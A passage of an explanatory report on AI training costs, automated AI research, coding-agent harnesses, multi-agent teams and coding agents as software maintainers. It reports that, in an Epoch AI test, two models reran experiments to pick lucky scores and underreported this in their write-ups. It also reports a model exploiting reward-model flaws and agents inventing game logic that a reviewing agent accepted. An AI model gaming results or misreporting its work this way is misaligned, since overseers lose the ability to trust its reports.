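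A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $230 million in chip rental, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. This assumes that an H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40 percent of that rate during training. The run would then take about 69 million chip-hours, priced at the September 2026 rent of $3.28 an hour. Large developers own or lease many of their chips and probably pay less per hour, but the largest runs use more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

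At such prices, even a small improvement in method can save enough to pay the people who find and maintain it. A 10 percent cut in compute saves $23 million on a run of this size. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest that Patel and Han used, costs about $23 in total, so the same cut saves $2.30. A small team would usually do better to buy more compute or start from somebody else's model. A large developer has a further reason to invest in methods if the gains from them grow with scale.

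The physical limits on compute are also getting closer. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At the same 40 percent utilization, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. Meta's planned Hyperion centre should have more than twice that capacity by January 2028. Centres of about a gigawatt, roughly the power demand of a million American homes, take about two years to build, so developers have to commit to the compute long before they know what methods they will use.

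The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the compute used for a training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the new chips doubles each year. That cannot continue for long unless chip production speeds up again or training runs last longer. Mertens and colleagues expect that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute growth does, because developers would have to rely more on better methods. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, those methods would also yield less.

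### Can AI find better methods?

Developers hope that AI systems will find better training methods themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an early test by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model improves by learning from its own earlier mistakes. They asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper describing it, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access.

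On a generous count, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower and appeared to copy techniques Sol already had access to. Sol's share fell to 15 percent when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that did not come from a new method. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the ones that happened to score best. Their records indicate that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measurements. A company that used such agents would need people to check every result, so it would save less labour than it had hoped.

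Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried the same and gave up after several failed experiments. So carrying out a known idea was difficult too. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

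METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

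The evidence is hard to check. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4-fold when it included models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

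In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80 percent. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more. In one of his models, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles. With the extra labour alone, it would rise by only 46 percent. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. Most studies of algorithmic progress use training compute, which does not include these experiments, so some of the progress they attribute to better methods also came from buying more compute.

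## Coding with language models: elaborate scaffolds or better-trained models

Developers can improve a trained language model's results by writing software around it, called a scaffold or, more recently, a harness. This software gives the model instructions and tools, and may also set the order of the model's steps. A scaffold is ordinary code that somebody has to maintain, and a better-trained model can make much of it unnecessary. Programming is a good subject for comparing scaffolds with better training because a computer can test the finished code.

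### A simple agent at work

A language model on its own only produces text. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which controls what the model sees, which actions it can take and how the system checks its work. The simplest harnesses let the model run one command at a time on a computer.

Suppose an online shop's website crashes on products without reviews. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and instructions for issuing commands. The model replies with a command that searches the code for the function that averages ratings. The scaffold runs it and adds the output, a file name and line number, to the conversation. The model then issues a command to open that file. The function divides by the number of reviews, so the model issues another command that adds a check for zero. It then runs the shop's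 tests. One fails because the code for another page still requires a number, so the model corrects that page and runs the tests again. When they pass, it sends an agreed signal and the scaffold saves the changes.

*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent whose central loop is about 100 lines long. No hand-written rule tells the agent to find the relevant function first or to rerun the tests.

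The loop is short but can use a lot of compute, because the model rereads the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over ten turns and 210,000 over twenty. Providers often charge less for text the model has already processed, but the total still grows faster than the number of turns.

### o1-ioi and o3 at a programming olympiad

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a hand-designed strategy with further training. OpenAI's system o1-ioi entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Contestants had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. Each problem had subtasks worth separate points, and only the best attempt at each subtask counted.

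OpenAI gave its reasoning model o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming problems. Engineers then designed a procedure for the contest. They split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and programs to check whether those inputs obeyed the problem's rules. The system kept 256 inputs per subtask, each of which passed at least three quarters of the checks.

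The system then ran all the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. Programs in the same group probably solve the problem in the same way or share the same mistake, so submitting one gives information about the rest. A formula ranked the groups using a learned estimate of quality, with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same group. The engineers set the penalties by simulating previous years' contests. Finally, the system submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks.

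OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a model trained with more reinforcement learning. From 1,024 attempts at each problem, OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most compute, without dividing the problems into subtasks or grouping the programs. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Method of choosing | Score |
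|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | Random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection strategy | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most compute used | 395.64 |

The strategy added 57 points to o1-ioi's score. But o1-ioi had written programs good enough for a gold medal, and the strategy failed to select many of them. Raising the submission limit added 206 points to the score from random selection, so the strategy recovered just over a quarter of the points lost to the limit.

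OpenAI also estimated the systems' ratings on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. The extra training raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807. Rejecting programs that failed the public example tests raised it to 2,092, and using the full strategy raised it to 2,214, so that one obvious rule accounted for 70 percent of the strategy's benefit. An early version of o3 reached 2,724 without any of the strategy.

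o3 had learned to do some of the strategy's work itself. For problems where it was hard to check an answer, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. OpenAI's engineers had built a similar comparison by hand for o1-ioi.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of training, because o3 also had newer training data and OpenAI did not disclose how much compute either system used. OpenAI did not try the full strategy with o3, so the strategy may still have added points. But o3 scored higher than o1-ioi did with 200 times as many submissions, so the strategy was no longer necessary for a gold medal.

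Hand-designed selection remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar sequence of generating, grouping, ranking and submitting programs to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to the gold-medal standard at IOI 2025. Developers were still using both approaches a year later. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines specialised training with a procedure that repeatedly refines the model's answers.

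### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also tried more elaborate methods while building its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes an unusual account of two that failed.

One was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. In principle, these scores show where the reasoning went wrong. But DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct. Labels from another model were not reliable enough, and people could not label steps at the necessary scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit flaws in the scores. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would have used more compute and complicated training.

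DeepSeek also tried tree search, inspired by AlphaZero. The model broke its answers into parts, and a search explored different continuations, using a second model to estimate how promising each one was. There were far more possibilities to search than in chess, because a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every point. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but this could leave the model stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The second model was also difficult to train, so the system did not keep improving through its own searches as AlphaZero had.

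DeepSeek's successful method mainly rewarded correct final answers, which a program could check against a known solution or a set of tests. It still needed a capable starting model. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer, and DeepSeek got substantial gains only with models of 32 billion or more. The finished R1 also went through several stages of training, including one on worked examples, so its development was only relatively simple.

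DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not prove that the abandoned methods cannot work, and it found that both can help a trained model choose among answers. Simple voting also helped R1, which solved 79.8 percent of problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with one attempt and 86.7 percent when it took the most common of 64 answers. The same vote raised GPT-4o, which had no such training, only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. Extra compute at the time of answering helped more after the training, but R1 had to generate 64 answers per problem to gain about seven points.

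### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

Contest problems are short and self-contained, whereas SWE-bench tests agents on 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. A problem counts as solved if the changed code passes the project's tests. Researchers often use a smaller subset, either Lite, which has 300 problems, or Verified, which has 500 that people have checked.

In 2024 a careful scaffold made a large difference. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that language models need their own kind of interface, as human programmers do. Their agent had special commands for searching and editing files. Its interface showed at most 100 lines of a file at once, shortened old outputs and rejected edits that contained obvious errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18 percent of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 11 percent when the same model had only an ordinary command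 line.

Without the editing command, the score fell to 10.3 percent. With a search tool that showed results one at a time, it was 12 percent, lower than with no search tool (15.7 percent), because the model wasted its budget looking through every result. These design choices suited the weaknesses of 2024 models, and each one added code to maintain.

A few months later, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether the model should decide what to do next. Their program always took the same steps. It narrowed the search from files to functions to lines, generated 40 possible repairs, tested them and chose the most common repair among those that did best in the tests. With GPT-4o it solved 32 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, more than any other open-source system at the time, for $0.70 a problem. SWE-agent's best result in their comparison was 23 percent at $1.62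 a problem, with a different model. Some commercial systems solved more, up to 43 percent.

Agentless is simpler than SWE-agent because it follows predictable steps, but those steps also contain hand-built knowledge about how to fix bugs. OpenAI used Agentless to test o1-preview, explaining that the model had not learned to use tools. Developers trained later models to run commands and edit files, which reduced the need for either Agentless's fixed sequence or SWE-agent's special commands.

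SWE-agent's developers then produced mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026) calls it "the minimal AI software engineering agent". The familiar figure of 100 lines covers only the central loop. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts the program at about 9,000 lines, although according to SWE-bench, the program's repository includes components that the benchmark does not use.

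The table includes 2026 results from *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Yang and colleagues averaged their costs over solved problems only.

| Agent | Model | Problems | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 18.0% | $1.67 |
| Agentless (2024) | GPT-4o | Lite | 32.0% | $0.70 |
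| mini-SWE-agent (2026) | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 97.0% | $1.29 |
| mini-SWE-agent (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Verified | 96.4% | $0.10 |

Lite and Verified contain different problems, so the scores are not directly comparable. But SWE-agent's interface added only seven points in 2024, much less than agents with only a command line gained in two years. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark because the best ones solve nearly all of it. Researchers still use mini-SWE-agent for harder tests. *CrossSWE* (November 2026), a benchmark of changes that span several code repositories, uses it to test five current models.

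Even a minimal scaffold like mini-SWE-agent changes over time. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the tool-calling format that developers now train models to produce. According to SWE-bench, results from the two versions may not be comparable.

### Less code, more compute

Vals AI also tested two models in commercial scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The minimal agent solved more problems in every case, but it was slower and more expensive.

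| Model | Scaffold | Solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

With Opus 4.8, mini-SWE-agent solved 14 more of the 500 problems than Claude Code and cost $625 more, or about $45 for each extra solution. With GPT-5.5, mini-SWE-agent's extra solutions over Codex cost about $11 each. The commercial scaffolds may have cost less because they handle the conversation more efficiently or because the model did less work in them. Vals AI doesn't report token counts for them, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

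A company choosing between the two kinds of scaffold has to compare the cost of compute with the cost of upkeep. Suppose it could build its own equivalent of Claude Code and maintain it with one engineer, at $200,000 a year. The scaffold would save $1.25 per problem, so the company would need to run 160,000 problems a year to cover the engineer's pay. If the company used Claude Code instead, Anthropic would do the maintenance.

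Changing the model can save much more than changing the scaffold. Running in mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 solved 88.8 percent of the problems, about the same as Opus 4.8, for roughly one cent each. Even a scaffold that eliminated that model's compute cost would save only a cent per problem, so it would have to handle 20 million problems a year to cover the same engineer's pay.

Elaborate scaffolds do not always save compute, either. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a test in which one model scored 52.1 percent in one harness and 57.8 percent in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens. The paper also reports that popular harnesses get more than two new versions a day, mostly with changes to prompts, tools and the way they manage the conversation. That is a lot of upkeep, although frequent releases also reflect competition for customers.

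*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that most of the scaffolding in commercial products is unnecessary for a good benchmark score. But that scaffolding prevents destructive actions, detects when an agent is stuck, shows users what is happening and lets them add their own tools. A company has to keep the code that protects its customers' files, even though SWE-bench doesn't measure that protection.

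### Where the scaffold still changes the result

An unsuitable scaffold can greatly lower a good model's score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 54 percent of a 50-problem sample from SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, but only 6 percent in a general-purpose agent. The SWE-agent run cost $259 and the other cost $87, so the better result also took more compute.

The choice of harness still made a large difference in 2026. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four harnesses on a set of command-line tasks. One model, MiniMax M3, scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents, but DeepSeek's model had its highest average score in DeepAgents. A team that tunes its harness to one model may therefore have to repeat the work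 when it changes models.

The gap between the best and worst scaffold is a poor measure of what good design adds, because a single bad scaffold can widen it, and so can chance. If repeated runs of the same agent varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, five identical scaffolds, each run once, would show an average gap of about 4.7 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes a benchmark on which five scaffolds differed by 4.9 points and twelve models by 16.8, mostly in single runs. Differences of 18 or 27 points are too large to attribute to this kind of variation. The paper also compared changes of scaffold with plain reruns and found real effects for particular combinations of model and scaffold, but no scaffold led consistently.

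Harder problems may also favour more elaborate tools. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) compared the minimal mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, averaging over four models. Mini-SWE-agent scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, 89.1 percent to 81.2, but lower on the harder SWE-bench Pro, 76.4 to 79.3. It was more reliable when the researchers altered the problems without changing their meaning, losing 1.9 points on Pro while OpenCode lost 3.7.

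The best-controlled example of a helpful scaffold is Lewis (2026), *Same Model, Different Harness*, which compared two versions of one harness with the model limited to 20,480 tokens of conversation. One version kept the full record. The other shortened old command outputs as space ran out and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169, and also helped three other models without retuning. The added rules are mechanical and contain no knowledge of particular programs, so they should be fairly easy to maintain. They probably help less when a model has room for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

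### One agent or several

Some scaffolds run several agents that divide the work or check each other. A team uses more compute than one agent, so a fair test must give the single agent the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They tested agents that worked separately, debated, worked under a coordinator, or did a mixture of these. The table shows the relative difference between the teams' success rates and a single agent's.

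| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another reads the news, and a coordinator can combine what they find. When building something in Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see. The total compute budget was fixed, so the messages between agents left less for reasoning.

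Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This threshold is a rough guide, because their formula explains only 37 percent of the variation between setups and they tested each setup on just 20 problems from SWE-bench. Command-line tasks were a partial exception, since a coordinated team did 19 percent worse than a single agent even though the single agent solved only 34 percent of them. If the pattern holds, teams will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models improve.

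The result was similar for agents that serve customers under a written policy. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent did better than a team at every level of model ability tested with the same simulated customer, and that it cost much less. Customers reveal what they want gradually, so a coordinator cannot divide the task in advance.

Teams of agents can still outperform single agents on long tasks. In *AgentRadio* (2026), four agents running Claude Opus 4.6 could follow each other's progress while they worked, and they solved 62.1 percent of the tasks at $19.45 per task. Taking the best of six independent attempts by a single agent cost $17.76 per task and solved only 37.9 percent, so the gain came from coordination and not just from a larger budget. A single attempt had solved 32.3 percent, well below Kim and colleagues' threshold.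 But one agent running the newer Opus 4.8 scored 57.2 percent on the same benchmark. Switching models would have given developers most of the improvement without any code for coordinating agents.

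## AI agents as maintainers of software

In most of the earlier cases, upkeep was expensive because people had to do it. Digital trained programmers for months before they could change XCON's rules, and Netflix left most of the prize-winning blend unused because of the engineering effort. Coding agents can now do some of this work. If they could do all of it cheaply, upkeep would no longer be a reason to prefer simple systems.

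Agents that reduce maintenance costs could keep a clever system cheaper for longer. In the break-even example, the clever system at first saves $3 million a year in compute, costs $1 million a year in extra staff, and stays cheaper for about 3.2 years as compute prices fall. Suppose agents cut the extra staff cost to $250,000 a year, including the price of running the agents. The system would then stay cheaper for about 7.2 years (2^(*t*/2) = 12, so *t* = 2 log₂ 12). Its net savings over that period would be $6.1 million, compared with $2.6 million over 3.2 years without agents, so the company could afford to spend more than twice as much on developing it.

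But agents can also add to the work. When changes cost less, a team makes more of them and ends up with more code, which somebody has to understand when it fails. If each change cost a quarter as much but the company made four times as many, the staff cost would return to $1 million and the break-even time to 3.2 years.

### Cheaper rewrites and more code to read

In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) contrasts this advice with a list of companies that are now doing such rewrites. GitHub, for example, used its Copilot coding agent to move the program that runs Copilot from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. The new version has about 800,000 lines. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) states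 that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

GitHub's AI-assisted rewrite of its Copilot runtime in Rust took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed changes that someone must approve before they enter the main code), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub used automated tests and human review. If a reviewer could read 500 lines an hour, reading all the new code as it arrived would have taken 110 hours a week, or nearly three full-time reviewers.

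Some rewrites also leave a company with more to maintain. Shopify is replacing the shared code for its mobile apps with separate versions for iPhones and Android phones, so its developers, or their agents, will have to build many features twice. In *Harness Engineering*, a blog post with the same title as the study of eleven coding agents, OpenAI's Ryan Lopopolo describes a product for which an agent wrote every line of code. He estimates that building it took a tenth as long as writing the code by hand would have. The product was only five months old, too new to show how much work it would take to maintain.

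### Changing the same code many times

Each SWE-bench task is a single repair, so an agent can get full marks for a clumsy change that makes the next one harder. Two benchmarks from March 2026 instead require agents to change the same code repeatedly.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 periods of development from 68 real Python projects. In an average period, the human developers made 71 successive changes over 233 days. AI agents start with the code from the beginning of a period and try to pass the tests for the version at the end. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them.

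Each round's score depends on the number of tests passed. If the old version passes 60 tests and the new one 100, an agent's version that passes 80 scores 0.5. A version that passes only 30 scores −0.5, because it has lost half of the original 60. The researchers average the scores across rounds, and can give later rounds more weight to penalise early shortcuts that cause trouble afterwards. When they gave later rounds more weight, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell in the ranking, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

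Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, broke none in more than half of the tasks. Agents would probably do better in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues did not let them run the tests before handing over their changes. The researchers also do not report how often the human developers broke tests, so the results do not show that agents are less careful than people. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company.

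The second benchmark, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents can build on their own earlier design decisions. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, searches for code with a certain structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to redo much of it. At each stage the agent sees its earlier code and the new requirements, but not the tests or its previous conversation.

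No agent completed any problem without a mistake. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the stages. This measure is harsh because an early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of the main features at 66.8 percent of stages.

The researchers also measured two kinds of untidiness. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wordy code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions. A function's complexity is the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. A 100-line function with 30 paths has a complexity of 300, the same as the combined complexity of 20 nine-line functions with five paths each. Only functions with more than 10 paths count as complicated, so a program made up of these 21 functions has an erosion of 0.5.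 Splitting up the long function would make the program's complexity easier to manage.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |
| Average for the agents | 0.68 | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-5.5, told only to solve the problem | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, also told which bad habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of the open-source projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding nearly identical code for each new option. Telling GPT-5.5 which habits to avoid made its code about as tidy as the open-source projects' code, but its code then passed all the tests at fewer stages. With such instructions, most models started with cleaner code, but the code still got worse with each stage.

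Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grows five times as fast per step in agents' code as in the open-source projects. This probably overstates the difference, because each stage adds a substantial feature while many changes to established projects are small. Nobody asked the agents to clean up their code between stages, either. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available.

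The average cost per stage rose 2.2-fold from the first stage to the last. GPT-5.5 averaged only $1.51 per stage, so a company might not notice the increase on its compute bill. It would matter more if a person had to find a fault in the 240-line function.

Chen and colleagues found that agents made shorter changes than the human developers had, which seems to conflict with the verbosity results. But their agents worked in programs that people had already organised, while those in SlopCodeBench had to organise their own. On the tasks they completed, all 20 models still produced code that scored worse than the human code on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account, although 15 followed formatting conventions better.

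Evidence from everyday development is thinner. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 open-source projects before and after January 2024, when coding assistants were becoming common. Erosion had risen in 59 percent of them, usually only slightly, but programs tend to erode as they age anyway. *TDAD* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 pull requests written by agents, in which failed automated checks and broken features were among the most common reasons for rejection. This doesn't show how many faults got through in the changes that projects accepted.

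### Migrations at Google and Bloomberg

Large companies regularly have to make the same kind of change in thousands of places in their code, for example when they replace an old software library. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 such migrations that three developers carried out over 12 months. A language model made 69 percent of the 93,574 edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand.

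Google's time estimates usually include finding the places to change, reviewing the changes and releasing them, according to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025). People still review the model's code as they would a colleague's. In another Google project, developers accepted about 87 percent of the generated code unchanged, and *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) names human review as the main bottleneck. If the company in the break-even example also halved its extra staff cost, its clever system would stay cheaper for 5.2 years.

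Bloomberg, the financial data company, tried migrations that its teams had put off because they were useful but never urgent. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. One replaced an old system for building C++ programs, and the other changed how Python programs are packaged with the libraries they need.

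| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories to migrate | about 6,700 | about 1,900 |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted after at least two months | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| The language model's task | Extract facts from the old build file | Write the new version |
| Average time for the model's work | 48 seconds | 7.2 minutes |

The old C++ build files had a standard format. The model copied their contents into a structured list, and ordinary templates turned the list into a new file. The migration program then built the project and ran its tests before sending the change for review. If a template contained a mistake, the developers could fix it once for every project.

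The Python programs varied much more, and the automatic checks were weaker. For example, a program that imports the PIL module needs the pillow package. If the model chose the wrong package, the program could still build and pass the checks, then fail when its owners ran it. The developers avoided some of these mistakes by using records of which modules programs had loaded, but the owners still had to test the result themselves. The projects' variety may also have lowered the acceptance rate.

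Teams accepted 729 changes in all. Bloomberg's developers estimate that making these by hand would have taken well over a thousand person-days, but they do not appear to have subtracted the time spent reviewing the changes or developing the migration software. The Python version of that software alone had about 4,300 lines of ordinary code and 3,600 lines of prompts and reference documents. However, the software is temporary, and each completed migration should reduce the upkeep of the program it changed.

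Most of the other pull requests got no decision. Of the 51 Python projects whose owners rejected the proposed change, 34 later completed the migration themselves. Corchero and colleagues conclude that generating the changes was the easier part, and that the bottleneck was the owners' work in reviewing, testing and releasing them.

### What the Codex data measures

The source code of OpenAI's Codex is public, so outsiders can see how much its developers add. In July 2026 Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors, using three language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each accepted change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of the days on which somebody contributed contained more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

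The 2 percent represents only two of 101 days, but the share was about 1 percent in each of the next two quarters, which had far more data. The rise in 2026 is therefore probably real, but its size is less certain, because the highest of the three estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or chosen different designs.

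The data is of little use for judging upkeep. The estimates cover writing and testing each change but not delays for review. They also do not record whether a change made the program easier or harder to maintain. If an agent introduces a fault and another agent repairs it the next week, both changes add to the total, so work on a program that needed constant repair could look highly productive.

### Rebuilding source code from finished programs

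Sometimes the owner of a program has only the compiled version, as with the SAT solver siege, whose source code seems to be lost. A compiler turns source code, which programmers can read and edit, into processor instructions, and usually discards the comments and most of the names. Without the source, even a small correction can be very difficult.

Video game enthusiasts have long recreated missing source code by hand, a process called decompilation, to find faults, modify games or run them on newer machines. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the new source code must produce exactly the same bytes as the published game when compiled with the original compiler. A moderately sized game used to take several people years, according to the administrator of decomp.dev, a website for such projects. On 15 October 2026 the administrator announced that the site was closing, saying that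 AI had made the work so easy that it had broken the community (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that decompilation suits agents because they can rewrite a function, compile it and compare the bytes with the original, then repeat this for hours without a person to judge the result. Many of the recent successes built on five or six years of volunteers' work, with agents finishing the part where such projects had usually stalled.

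*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project to rebuild a 2009 shooting game without such a check. Three agents rewrote the game's functions while a fourth reviewed their work. After a month they had covered about 80 percent of the game, which could start and load its maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts. They had also replaced simple reads from memory with much slower table searches.

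The reviewing agent missed many of these errors because nobody had defined what counted as correct. It also tended to accept the explanations other agents wrote beside their changes. Heumann concluded that the project needed an automatic pass-or-fail comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83 percent of the functions now match byte for byte.

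Decompiled code that compiles to exactly the original bytes can still be hard to maintain. Since the compiler discards names, a variable called "health" and one called "v3" can produce the same bytes. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* therefore recommends code that a programmer of the time might plausibly have written, without odd constructions that only reproduce a compiler quirk. Someone still has to judge whether the code meets that standard. The administrator of decomp.dev complained of people who took volunteers' unfinished work and raced to release versions that barely ran.

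The comparison can only confirm that the new source code does what the old program did, including its mistakes. A bank could use the same approach to replace an old accounting program by checking that both versions give the same results on past transactions. But when the bank wants to correct a mistake or follow a new tax rule, it can't rely on the old program for the right answers, and somebody has to specify them.

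### The work that falls least

What is correct often depends on facts outside the code. XCON needed 50 rules to address a factory manager's complaint about added parts. An agent today might write those rules in minutes, but someone would still have to tell it what the factory wanted.

Testing takes less work when a computer can run the tests, but people have to make sure the tests are good enough. As language models improved, Bloomberg's developers gave them more of the writing and kept all the checks in ordinary code. In *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, Smith (2026) similarly concludes from Anthropic's move of a major service from Python to Rust that generating code is becoming easier than proving it works.

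Someone also has to take responsibility for each change. At Bloomberg, the team that owned a program had to deal with any failure, so it had good reason to test changes written by another team's software. An agent can prepare the evidence for deciding whether to accept a change, but the owners still need enough time and understanding to assess that evidence.

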